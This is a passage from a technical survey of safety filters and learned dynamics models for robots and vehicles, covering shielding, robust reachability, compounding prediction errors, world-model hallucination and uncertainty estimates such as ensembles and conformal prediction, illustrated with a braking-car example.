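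Small corrections can preserve more of the task than switching does. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues tested a robot arm on picking up an open bag without spilling the contents. It succeeded in 38% of trials with a switching filter and in 80% with their smoother filter. Switching could prevent a spill but also stop the arm from lifting the bag. The two filters used differently trained value functions, so the gain is not due to the smoother correction alone.

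A designer who has a reliable backup policy can build a filter without computing V. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such designs. In *model predictive shielding*, the filter simulates the task policy for one control interval and the backup policy after that. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in a terminal safe set, the task policy may act for that interval. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

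Kim and colleagues criticize this test for judging the task policy by whether the backup would succeed. For example, a car might be about to leave the road by an exit 10 m before a wall, with straight-line braking as its backup policy. At 22 m from the wall it can no longer stop in time, so model predictive shielding would reject the plan and brake, causing a crash that the planned exit would have avoided. The *gatekeeper* method tries different times for handing over to the backup and keeps the latest one that works. It would find that the car can take the exit and then brake. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the task policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does. However, gatekeeper has to predict the task policy over a longer period, and its result depends on how far ahead it searches.

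### Allowing for bounded error

A real model has errors, and the methods above can allow for them if an engineer knows how large they can be. The engineer adds a disturbance d to the dynamics, which may take any value in a known range, and assumes the worst:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of [ min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) ] }

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a game in which the opponent chooses d after seeing the controller's action. For any action a drone takes, one of the possible gusts will be the worst, and a guarantee has to cover that gust even though the wind doesn't respond to the drone's commands.

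Suppose the car's braking deceleration b may be anywhere from 6 to 8 m/s², depending on the road. The highest speed from which the car can stop within 30 m is √(2 × b × 30), which is 21.9 m/s for b = 8 and 19.0 m/s for b = 6. A controller that doesn't know b has to assume the worst case, 6, so it must drive the car 13% slower than it could if it knew that b was 8.

Searching over every possible disturbance at each step would slow down a model predictive controller. *Tube methods* avoid this search. The controller plans a path for a plant without disturbances, and a separate feedback rule steers the real plant back towards that path. The engineer works out in advance how far the real plant can stray, which defines a tube around the planned path, and *tightens* the constraints by the same distance. If the planned path satisfies the tightened constraints, the real plant will satisfy the original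 ones.

For example, suppose disturbances can push the car 0.2 m off its planned position between updates, while feedback halves any error that already exists. The error can then never exceed 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4 m. If feedback needs 1 m/s² of braking in reserve, the plan may use only 7 of the available 8 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 28.6 m, and with the extra 0.4 m the plan requires 29 m instead of 25 m. Without feedback, the position errors would keep adding up, so the engineer would have to tighten the constraints further at every step of the horizon.

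Barrier functions tolerate some modelling error. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, analyse what happens when the real dynamics differ from the model. Ames and colleagues note that if noise or modelling error pushes the plant out of the safe set, the barrier condition drives it back. This works only if h is more conservative than V, because if h equals V, a negative value means that no action can prevent the failure. For example, if an engineer designs h for braking at 6 m/s² and the car can brake at 8 m/s², full braking at a speed of 20 m/s raises a negative h at a rate of 6.7 m/s.

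### The price of caution

Wider error bounds make the safe set smaller, which can cause the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the exit ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic.

A designer can recover some performance by accepting a small probability of failure. If 99% of roads allow braking of at least 7 m/s², the car can travel at 20.5 m/s instead of 19.0, but it may hit the wall on the remaining 1%. Hsu and colleagues consider such guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner that occasionally bumps into things. They are more doubtful about cars, where the most dangerous events are often rare and can go unnoticed in a statistical assessment.

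The worst-case guarantee holds only while the error stays within its assumed bounds. On an icy road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², a car travelling at the "safe" 19 m/s would need 60 m to stop. Hsu and colleagues compare the assumed bounds to an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which engineers have designed a system to work.

### Why exact computation fails with many variables

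To solve the reachability equation numerically, a computer usually stores V at the points of a grid. The car needs only two variables, distance and speed, and a grid with 51 values of each has 2,601 points. Each additional variable multiplies the number of points by 51.

Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to recompute V while a robot is moving. On a workstation card, it solved a pursuit problem with three variables in 9 milliseconds, using 51 grid points per variable. A pursuit problem with four variables has 6.8 million points at the same resolution and took 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times too long for a controller that acts 30 times a second. Reducing the grid to 31 points per variable cut the time to 16 milliseconds, but 31 points covering distances from 0 to 100 m would be 3.3 m apart, too coarse to measure a 5 m margin well.

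With six variables, a grid with 51 points per variable has 17.6 billion points. Storing one number for each would take 70 gigabytes, but the card has only 20. With ten variables, as in one of the drone models that Bansal and colleagues discuss, the grid would take almost 500 million gigabytes. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that their solver does not change this exponential growth.

Engineers have traditionally computed V before the robot is used, which typically takes minutes to hours per case, and stored the result as a table. Computing V in advance gives the processor more time but doesn't solve the memory problem, and the table becomes outdated if the wind, the obstacles or the robot's dynamics change.

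Some systems can be *decomposed* into smaller ones that a computer can handle separately. Bansal and colleagues report results obtained this way for drone models with six and ten variables. For some systems the result is exact. For others, the engineer has to treat the variables that link the parts as worst-case disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but makes the margin more pessimistic.

Model predictive control needs no grid because it searches from a single state. But the search must finish before the next action is due, and with nonlinear dynamics it may miss a safe plan that exists. *Physical AI* therefore requires a filter to have a fallback for when its optimisation fails. With a terminal safe set, the controller can continue with the rest of its last valid plan. A neural network can also approximate V for systems with many variables and return values quickly, but Weekly and Bayen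 note that these values are harder to certify than those from a grid.

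## Learning the dynamics and how prediction errors grow

Predictive control, reachability analysis and barrier functions all require a dynamics model. Many plants don't have one, so engineers fit a model to recorded state transitions, typically by minimising the average squared error between the predicted and recorded next states. Fitting methods differ mainly in how much of the model the engineer fixes beforehand, with the rest determined from the data.

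### Ways of fitting a model

*System identification* starts from known equations and estimates the constants in them, such as the mass of a robot's component, an example given in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022). The method needs equations of the right form, and because only a few numbers are unknown, it can work with little data. However, the constants can only be estimated from data that depend on them. Suppose an engineer models a car's deceleration as proportional to the pressure on the brake pedal, and recordings show 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 m/s² at 10%, 20% and 30% of full pressure. The fitted line gives 8 m/s² at full pressure. If the tyres can only grip up to 6 m/s², the model is exact over the recorded range, but the deceleration it predicts for an emergency stop at full pressure is a third too high.

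A *Gaussian process* predicts by comparing a new case with the recorded ones. The engineer chooses a formula for how similar two inputs are, and the prediction is a weighted combination of the recorded outcomes. The method also gives an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data. Far from all data, the prediction returns to a default value, often zero. For the car, a default of zero deceleration at full pedal pressure would be badly wrong, but the controller could use the wide uncertainty to act more cautiously. That uncertainty is only as reliable as the similarity formula. Exact computation is also slow for large datasets, since ten times as many examples take about a thousand times as long. Lambert and colleagues note that Gaussian processes have not scaled as well as deep learning to plants with many variables and large datasets.

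A *neural network* needs no equations and can handle large datasets, but it needs examples spread over all the states and actions that matter. Outside the range of those examples, its output depends on its architecture and on chance details of training. If a network has learned only from gentle braking, its predictions for hard braking could continue the straight-line trend in that data or bend away from it, and a plain network's output doesn't show that the prediction is unreliable.

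*Hybrid models* use known physics for part of the prediction. The simplest kind predicts the next state by adding a learned correction to the result of the physical equations, which leaves the network less to learn. The engineer can make the correction shrink to zero in regions far from the training data, where the hybrid then has the same error as the equations. Other designs build the physics into the model's structure. Lambert and colleagues describe Lagrangian neural networks, which restrict the learned dynamics to smooth mechanical motion. They need less data for plants that move that way, but the restriction doesn't suit impacts or sudden slips. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, point to PIN-WM, which contains the equations of rigid-body motion and learns the bodies' physical parameters from data.

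### Should physics constrain the learned part?

Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, argues that it should, at least for power networks, cooling systems and chemical plants. A *reduced-order model* compresses a detailed physical description, such as the air temperature at every point in a room, into a few numbers and predicts how those numbers change. Ghosh's main example is a data centre with about a hundred temperature sensors. Engineers extracted the recurring patterns in the measured temperatures and found that ten or fewer coefficients described the state of the whole room. The model predicted how these coefficients would respond to new settings of the cooling units. Before each prediction, it also computed a bound on its error, which was a few percent within the range of the training conditions and about ten percent outside it. The engineers did not trust predictions beyond some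 tens of seconds. The controller reduced cooling energy by tens of percent compared with the cautious fixed settings it replaced.

Ghosh argues that learned world models lack such a bound and that it matters more to operators than average accuracy. The most informative data about a plant come from faults and exceeded limits, which prudent operators avoid, so physics has to make up for the missing data. He also distinguishes between models whose structure prevents them from violating an energy balance and networks that are only penalised for violations during training. The penalty can stop working on unfamiliar inputs, and the network may then predict something that looks plausible but is physically impossible.

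The opposing case, much of which Ghosh sets out himself, is that learning can overcome limits the classical models reached. A fixed set of patterns is a very inefficient way to describe a travelling front, such as a moving plume of hot air, and a neural network is not confined to such a set. Engineers had to recalibrate the classical models for every building, while a network trained on many buildings might need only a little data from a new one. Learned models have also produced stable predictions over much longer periods, although without guarantees. *SkyJEPA* (2026) gives a practical example, in which a latent world model trained entirely on simulations with varied physical parameters controlled real quadrotor drones outdoors without further training. The system does not rely on general learning alone, because a physics-inspired component converts the model's latent states into physical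 ones.

Ghosh's position paper takes its main example from a single facility. The patterns in that example came from measurements, so it supports the argument for error bounds better than the argument for conservation laws. A model with the correct physical structure can also have the wrong constants. For example, a car model can conserve energy perfectly and still predict a 25 m stop on a road where the car needs 33.3 m. Ghosh suggests generating actions with a learned model and using a reduced-order model with known error bounds to check them and reject them if necessary. That would work only for actions within the range the reduced-order model covers.

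### How one-step errors accumulate

To predict more than one step ahead, a controller feeds each prediction back into the model as the next starting state. The resulting sequence is called a *rollout*. From the second step on, the model starts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

Let e be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state. Let L be the model's *sensitivity*, meaning that if two starting states are a distance d apart, the predictions from them are at most L × d apart. If the error after h steps is E_h, the next step adds a new error of at most e and turns the old one into at most L × E_h:

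E_{h+1} ≤ e + L E_h

From an exactly measured state, the bound is e after one step, e + Le after two and e + Le + L²e after three. Adding up the series for H steps gives

E_H ≤ e (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply He when L = 1. *SJEPA* (2026) proves this bound with an additional term, L^H E_0, for an error E_0 in the starting state. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an earlier version for models that predict probability distributions.

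With a one-step error of 0.01 m, the bound depends strongly on L:

| Sensitivity L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.099 m | never exceeds 0.1 m |
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.5 m | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | 11.6 m | grows exponentially |

The bound also applies to margins. If the limit is a distance, a position error of 0.1 m changes the current margin by at most 0.1 m. Each plan's smallest margin is therefore wrong by at most the largest error along its path, and so is the recoverable margin V over the same number of steps. A controller can subtract the bound from its computed V and rely on what remains. With L = 1.1 and a computed margin of 5 m, it could rely on 4.84 m over ten steps, but on no margin over fifty.

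### Unstable plants

A plant is *unstable* when small deviations grow by themselves, as with a broom balanced on an open hand. An accurate model of such a plant must reproduce that growth, so its L must stay above 1 even if better training reduces e. With L = 1.1 and e = 0.01 m, the bound stays under 1 m for 25 steps. Halving e extends this to 31 steps, and dividing e by ten extends it to only 48.

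Lambert and colleagues measured this effect by training neural networks on simulated linear plants with three state variables. They varied the plants' *poles*, which determine how fast deviations shrink or grow from one step to the next. For clearly stable plants, the prediction error soon settled at a constant level. The error rose sharply as the poles approached 1, the threshold of instability, and beyond 1 it grew too fast to plot. The choice of network affected the error less than the plant did.

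Errors can also accumulate quickly without instability. If a model assumes braking at 8 m/s² on a road that allows only 6, its speed error grows by 2 m/s every second, so its position error after t seconds of braking is t² metres, or 6.25 m after 2.5 seconds. However, the bound describes the worst case, and actual errors may partly cancel. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models over growing horizons and found that the error of one, MoSim, was fairly low at first but later grew exponentially. The errors of the other three changed much less. For a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

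Frequent measurement helps because each new reading restarts the rollout from a nearly correct state. Feedback within the plan also helps because it lowers the effective L, which was 0.5 for the tube around the car's planned path. Neither reduces how far ahead the controller needs to look, which was 2.5 seconds for the car on the slippery road.

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes L above 1 as normal for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects by touch. It proposes training a model to predict the state many steps ahead directly, which avoids feeding predictions back into the model. But the distant state can be harder to learn, and V depends on the whole path, so it can't be computed from the endpoint alone.

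### Why optimisers find a model's errors

The error bound requires the one-step error to stay below e at every state the rollout visits. Engineers usually measure an average error on data similar to the training data, but an optimiser can move to states unlike those in the data. It searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome, which may look best because the model overrates it. *RENEW* (2026) defines *model exploitation* as a policy finding transitions that the model gets wrong and using them to score highly in the model but not in the real environment.

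Random errors are enough to cause this. Suppose a hundred plans would each leave a real margin of 2 m, and the model's estimates of those margins have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 m. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 4.5 m. V is also a maximum over plans, so errors in the model tend to inflate it in the same way.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model can be exploitable no matter how accurate it is in the ordinary sense. A model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the true environment. Unless exactly the same small policy changes are improvements in both the model and the environment, some small change will raise the score in the model and lower it in the environment. So if a set of policies allows continuous variation, every imperfect model is exploitable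 on it, unless the model preserves the whole ranking of policies or all the policies score the same.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, and it counts even a negligible reversal. It also proves only that a misranked pair exists, which an optimiser may never encounter. The paper therefore calculates how far ahead a controller can plan without a reversal larger than a tolerance ε:

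H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

Here δ is the largest difference between the model's and the environment's probabilities for any set of outcomes of a single step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold extends it to 101 steps. These figures apply to discounted sums of rewards, so they do not directly bound the error in V.

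### Short rollouts and penalties

The best-known remedies date from 2018 to 2020. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling, 2018) trained several networks on the same data and scored each plan by running it through all of them, so a plan that only one network scored too highly lost much of its advantage. MBPO (2019) kept its rollouts short and started them from states in the recorded data, so errors had little time to grow. Lambert and colleagues object that short rollouts give up much of the benefit of a model, which is to anticipate the future.

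MOPO and MOReL (both 2020) were designed for *offline* learning, in which the computer learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions on the plant. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty. Suppose one plan scores 12 with an uncertainty of 4 and another scores 10 with an uncertainty of 1. A penalty of one point per unit of uncertainty lowers the scores to 8 and 9, so the second plan now ranks higher. MOReL sends the rollout into a permanent bad state whenever the model is too uncertain, so unfamiliar transitions act like a failure set. Both methods rely on the uncertainty estimate being high where the model is wrong.

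In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) dispute that rollouts have to be short. They point out that a learning algorithm has to estimate the value of everything after a rollout ends, and that it tends to overestimate this value for unfamiliar actions. A longer rollout gives that estimate less weight. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, its weight is 95% after 5 steps and 13% after 200. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, stops a rollout when the predictions from an ensemble of models differ too much, and it routinely predicts 64 to 512 steps. On 33 simulated datasets, it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven.

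Ni and colleagues also show a drawback of caution. In their simplest test, an agent chooses between an option that gives a reward half the time and one that is absent from the data. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent never tries the second option, even when it is better. NEUBAY tries it briefly and keeps whichever option gives more reward. That is sensible when a bad trial loses a few points, but near a physical limit it could cause an accident.

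Some researchers still find short horizons useful. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task that requires swinging a two-link pendulum upright, and attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) reports less exploitation of model errors when the learning algorithm accounts for the model's uncertainty.

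### Hallucinated rollouts

World models that predict video can fail without visible signs. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) defines a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but does not match the real dynamics. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated control tasks and found three kinds of hallucination, each of which would affect an operating margin differently.

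In a *perceptual* hallucination, the model misreads the scene before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data, so the distances to the walls are wrong from the start. In an *action-ignoring* hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. The model might predict nearly the same result for braking and coasting, so a planner cannot tell which is better. In a *scene-diverging* hallucination, the rollout includes an impossible event, such as a ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

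Hansen and Wang attribute all three mainly to gaps in the training data. They computed several warning signals from the model itself, such as how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again. Each signal's correlation with the actual rollout error was about 0.8 in magnitude. Sampling all tasks equally during further training improved predictions on the 200 familiar tasks but had almost no effect on ten new ones. On the new tasks, the rollouts remained about 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame, or roughly 17 times the squared error.

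New data did help. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories for each new task in various ways, retrained the model and used it for predictive control. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.12.

| Source of new data | Image reconstruction | Rollout compared with repeating the last frame | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 dB | −12.5 dB | 0.28 |
| Controls left at zero | 34.7 dB | +0.7 dB | 0.16 |
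| Random actions | 35.8 dB | +2.7 dB | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen by a warning signal | 36.1 dB | +3.0 dB | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 dB | +2.8 dB | 0.36 |
| Human play | 37.1 dB | +3.9 dB | 0.36 |

These results support the claim that more coverage reduces hallucination, at least in simulation and for models of this size. They are less encouraging for a plant near its limits, because the warning-signal method deliberately takes the actions whose outcomes the model is least likely to predict correctly. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real plant those may be the actions that Ghosh's prudent operator refuses to take.

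The table also shows that image quality can be a poor predictor of usefulness for control. Recordings with the controls at zero made the model's images and rollouts far more accurate but lowered the control score from 0.28 to 0.16. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little, but random actions gave the same pattern.

Chen and Zhu argue more generally that visual realism is an unreliable sign of physical understanding. They distinguish visual flaws, such as blurred textures, from errors in the dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. According to their survey, standard scores for video realism correlate only weakly with success in planning, though they cite no study for this claim. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tested video generators on simple mechanics and found that convincing videos often violated balance, torque and inertia. *Interpreting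 Physics in Video World Models* (2026) also describes the correlation between realism and physical correctness as weak.

Chen and Zhu nevertheless consider visual fidelity necessary. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) disagrees, since a model may capture everything relevant to a decision and still produce poor images. For tracking a margin, the location of the errors matters more than overall image quality. *ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors of a robot world model often concentrate around moving arms, handled objects and points of contact. *MEND* (2026) similarly finds that hallucinations are local and become more concentrated as they grow. The average error over the whole image can therefore be low even when the model gets the distance between a gripper and a glass wrong by more than the distance itself.

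## Measuring what a learned model does not know

To subtract a bound on its prediction error from the recoverable margin V, a controller needs an error bar that widens where data are thin, not just a single average error. Gaussian processes and ensembles of neural networks calculate error bars from the model itself, while conformal prediction derives them from the model's errors on held-out data.

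### Gaussian process variance

A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity k(z, z′) between two inputs, where each input combines a state and an action. Let the vector **k** hold the similarities between a new input z and the recorded inputs, and let the matrix K hold the similarities among the recorded inputs. If y stands for the recorded outcomes and s² for the variance of the measurement noise, then

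mean = **k**ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(z, z) − **k**ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ **k**

The term k(z, z) is the variance before any data arrive, and the second term is the amount that the data remove.

Suppose an engineer initially assumes a standard deviation of 4 m/s² for a car's deceleration at every pedal pressure, then records the deceleration once, without noise, at 30% of full pressure. A common formula sets the correlation between the decelerations at two pressures to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the difference between the pressures and ℓ is a length scale the engineer chooses. If ℓ is 20 percentage points, the standard deviation at full pressure is still 4.0 m/s² after the recording. If ℓ is 200 points, it falls to 1.4 m/s². The difference comes entirely from the engineer's assumption about how smoothly deceleration changes with pressure.

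The variance formula also doesn't contain the recorded outcomes, y, so with a fixed similarity formula, the error bar would be just as narrow if those outcomes contradicted the model's predictions. Engineers usually tune ℓ to fit the outcomes, but recordings of gentle braking can only show how smooth the response is during gentle braking.

To turn a standard deviation into a guarantee, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a theorem about how far the real dynamics can be from the predicted mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is at most √β standard deviations for all states and actions at once, where

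√β = B + √[ ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(n/δ) ]

Here n is the number of state variables, and B is an upper limit on the *norm* of the dynamics, which measures how large and uneven the function is. The determinant grows as data arrive. For a car with four state variables, δ = 0.05, B = 2 and a log-determinant of 10, √β is 6.3, so the guaranteed error bar is about three times as wide as the usual two standard deviations.

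The engineer has to know B in advance, and the noise must stay within known limits. Data cannot confirm B, because a function can be smooth across the recorded data and change sharply elsewhere, as when a tyre suddenly loses its grip. The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) needs similar limits. When no prior knowledge is available, the paper suggests overestimating them, which preserves the guarantee but slows learning.

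### Disagreement within an ensemble

For large datasets, engineers often train an *ensemble* of neural networks instead. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Each network predicts a mean outcome and the variance of the noise around it. The average of these noise variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. The total variance is the sum of the two.

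The following made-up example shows five networks predicting a car's deceleration, in m/s², after training on many gentle stops and few hard ones.

| | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 5.0, 6.5, 6.5, 8.0, 9.0 |
| Average of the means | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Average noise variance (aleatoric) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the means (epistemic) | 0.02 | 1.90 |
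| Total variance | 0.11 | 1.99 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.33 | 1.41 |

Recording more hard stops should reduce the 1.90 but would leave the 0.09 as it is.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, use this split to decide where a controller may rely on the model. They divide the noise variance by the total variance, average the result over the state variables, and allow a plan only if this average exceeds a threshold. In the example, the ratio is 0.82 for gentle braking and 0.05 for hard braking. Their experiments used thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, so gentle braking would pass only at 0.7 and hard braking would fail at both. (Their averages give more weight to networks that predict less noise, which makes no difference here because all five predict the same amount.) Because the test uses a ratio,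 it allows more disagreement between the networks when the plant is noisier.

Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks with the same design and the same data can make the same mistake. If all the hard stops in the data were on dry roads and the model has no input for the road surface, all five networks may predict a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a slippery road. Frauenknecht and colleagues have to assume that the model's bias is negligible wherever the networks agree closely enough.

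### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't require any assumption about the smoothness of the plant or the design of the model. It only needs recorded trajectories that the engineers did not use for training. For an error rate of 5%, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect 99 such trajectories, called the calibration set.
2. Run the model from the start of each trajectory with the recorded actions. The trajectory's *score* is the largest distance between the predicted and recorded positions at any time.
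3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 95th smallest score as the threshold.

With n trajectories and an error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. If n is 99 and α is 5%, a new trajectory from the same source brings the number of scores to 100. Nothing distinguishes the new trajectory from the others, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five largest, which happens with a probability of 5%.

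If the threshold is 0.8 m, the real path will stay within 0.8 m of the predicted one on at least 95% of new trajectories. A controller that predicts a smallest margin of 5 m along such a path could count on at least 4.2 m. Each score has to cover a whole trajectory because errors at successive moments of one drive tend to be similar. 99 moments from a single drive would therefore contain much less information than 99 drives.

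Lower error rates require more data, from at least 19 trajectories for a 5% rate to at least 999 for a 0.1% rate. At these minimums, the threshold is the largest score.

The guarantee is an average over all the trajectories the source produces. If one drive in ten includes an emergency stop, the model's error could exceed the threshold in half of those drives and in none of the others, and the overall rate would still be 5%. The guarantee also averages over the possible calibration sets. For a single set of 99 trajectories, the actual rate is typically between about 3% and 7%. The guarantee does not limit the size of errors above the threshold.

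A controller can also invalidate the guarantee through its own behaviour. If the calibration set contains human driving and the controller brakes later and harder than people do, its drives no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Planning has a similar effect because it favours plans whose margins the model overestimates. Engineers can recalibrate on the controller's own drives, but the new threshold changes its behaviour again. Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the threshold during operation.

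Engineers can also combine conformal prediction with an ensemble by dividing each error by the ensemble's standard deviation before sorting. The threshold is then a number of standard deviations, so the error bar is wider where the networks' predictions differ more, but the guarantee still holds only on average across predictions.

### From an error bar to a smaller margin

In predictive control, the error bar at each step becomes the width of a tube around the planned path. Frauenknecht and colleagues build such tubes from an ensemble for a predictive safety filter called UPSi. The tube's half-width grows like the error in a rollout. Each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor, which feedback can reduce, and adds the maximum contribution from noise. For nonlinear dynamics, Frauenknecht and colleagues add a term for the error from linearizing them around the planned path.

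The car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall, can stop with 5 m to spare. Braking takes 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps at ten predictions a second. If noise shifts the position by up to 0.3 m per step, three times its standard deviation of 0.1 m, the shifts add up to a half-width of 7.5 m without feedback, more than the entire margin. If feedback halves the accumulated deviation at every step, the half-width never exceeds 0.6 m. This leaves 4.4 m of the margin, less the distance given up to keep some braking in reserve for the feedback.

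A simpler calculation adds variances instead of half-widths. Without feedback, it gives a half-width of 3 × 0.1 × √25 = 1.5 m. This is realistic for independent noise, which partly cancels out, but it doesn't cover the case where all 25 disturbances push the car the same way.

UPSi widens the tube only to account for noise, and uses disagreement between the networks to rule out plans that enter poorly known regions. Suppose the networks agree closely enough only about braking at up to 3 m/s². The filter would then reject any plan that relied on harder braking, so at 30 m from the wall it could allow at most 13.4 m/s, compared with 21.9 m/s for a car that can rely on braking at 8 m/s². The permitted region grows as the model learns from more data.

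The proof that the tube contains every possible path assumes that the networks don't underestimate the noise in the permitted region and the engineer knows how sharply the dynamics and the noise can change. The filter also needs an initial controller that already keeps the plant safe. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the tube on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with the required constants known and a model trained on 30,000 rollouts. The tube contained the paths of all 100,000 simulated runs.

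Frauenknecht and colleagues then used the filter while a reinforcement learning algorithm explored three simulated plants. These runs used the simpler calculation and no feedback, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantees. The filter still allowed fewer constraint violations than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter that does not restrict plans to well-known regions. The learning algorithm performed about as well as it did without a filter. Ranges in the table show the lowest and highest results over eight repetitions.

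| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Steps with no valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps with no valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions that UPSi changed after training | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Time UPSi needed per action | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

A real drone could not wait ten seconds for each action. The drone's tube was also set to contain only 40% of the predicted noise distribution, so the results give little evidence of how a worst-case tube would perform on the drone.

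### Collecting data safely

More data can narrow the error bars, but the controller must collect it without breaking a constraint. SageDynX, an algorithm by Prajapat and colleagues, does this during normal operation and never needs to reset the plant. It considers every dynamics function that fits within the error bars of a Gaussian process. Each plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set for all of these functions, so epistemic uncertainty directly widens the tube. If the data are consistent with any braking rate between 7 and 9 m/s², the car must plan for a stop of 28.6 m, which leaves a margin of 1.4 m. Narrowing the range to between 7.8 and 8.2 m/s² increases the margin to 4.4 m.

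When SageDynX explores, it must also choose a plan that, under at least one of the possible functions, leads to a state with a wide error bar. The real plant may not reach that state, because that function may be wrong. But if the plant deviates far enough from the predicted path, it has passed through some other poorly known state on the way, so the algorithm gains useful data in either case.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the plant stays safe throughout and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. Besides the limits on B and the noise, the proof requires a safe set in which the controller already has an accurate model and can steer from any state to any other. The algorithm cannot discover a safe way of operating if every route to it passes through unsafe states. The guarantee also weakens exponentially with the horizon length when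 the dynamics amplify small deviations.

SageDynX followed a reference path in simulations of a car with four state variables and a drone with six. Its accumulated deviation from the path of a controller given the exact dynamics was about a tenth that of two alternatives. One alternative did not learn, and the other explored before starting the task. Computing the car's next control sequence took 32 milliseconds on average. The program reaches this speed by checking a finite sample of the possible functions.

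Brogat-Motte and colleagues estimate the safety of a control plan without first computing a tube. Their program runs a plan many times and records how often the plant is within the safe region at each moment. It uses a method closely related to Gaussian processes to predict this proportion for untried plans. It accepts a plan only if the predicted probability minus its error bar is at least 1 − ε. For example, a prediction of 0.97 with an error bar of 0.04 passes for ε = 0.1 and fails for ε = 0.05. The program next tries the accepted plan with the most uncertain prediction. The method requires at least one plan known to be safe, a smooth relation between plans and outcomes, and a way to return the plant to its starting conditions.

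Its definition of safety is weaker than it may appear, because it considers the probability of being safe at each moment separately and takes the lowest. Suppose 5% of runs are outside the safe region at each of ten moments, with different runs outside each time. The plan counts as 95% safe, although half of all runs leave the safe region at some point. A margin requires the probability that a run stays safe throughout.

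Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object moving in a plane with random disturbances. After 1,000 rounds of exploration, they predicted the probability that each of 1,000 randomly chosen plans was safe. With ε = 0.1, the mean squared error was 0.70, which is very high for probabilities. It was 0.37 with ε = 0.5 and 0.0023 with no safety requirement. The strict requirement had kept exploration close to the initial plan. This kind of model predicts values near zero far from its data, so most of the errors probably came from treating safe plans as unsafe. Such errors don't endanger the plant, but they leave the controller fewer plans to choose from.

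### Confidence maps for video models

Video models can have billions of parameters, so training and running several copies takes a great deal of compute. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a smaller network that reads the internal features of one video model. This network estimates the probability that the error in each small part of the predicted latent image is below a chosen limit. The method, called C3, converts these estimates into a coloured map over the video.

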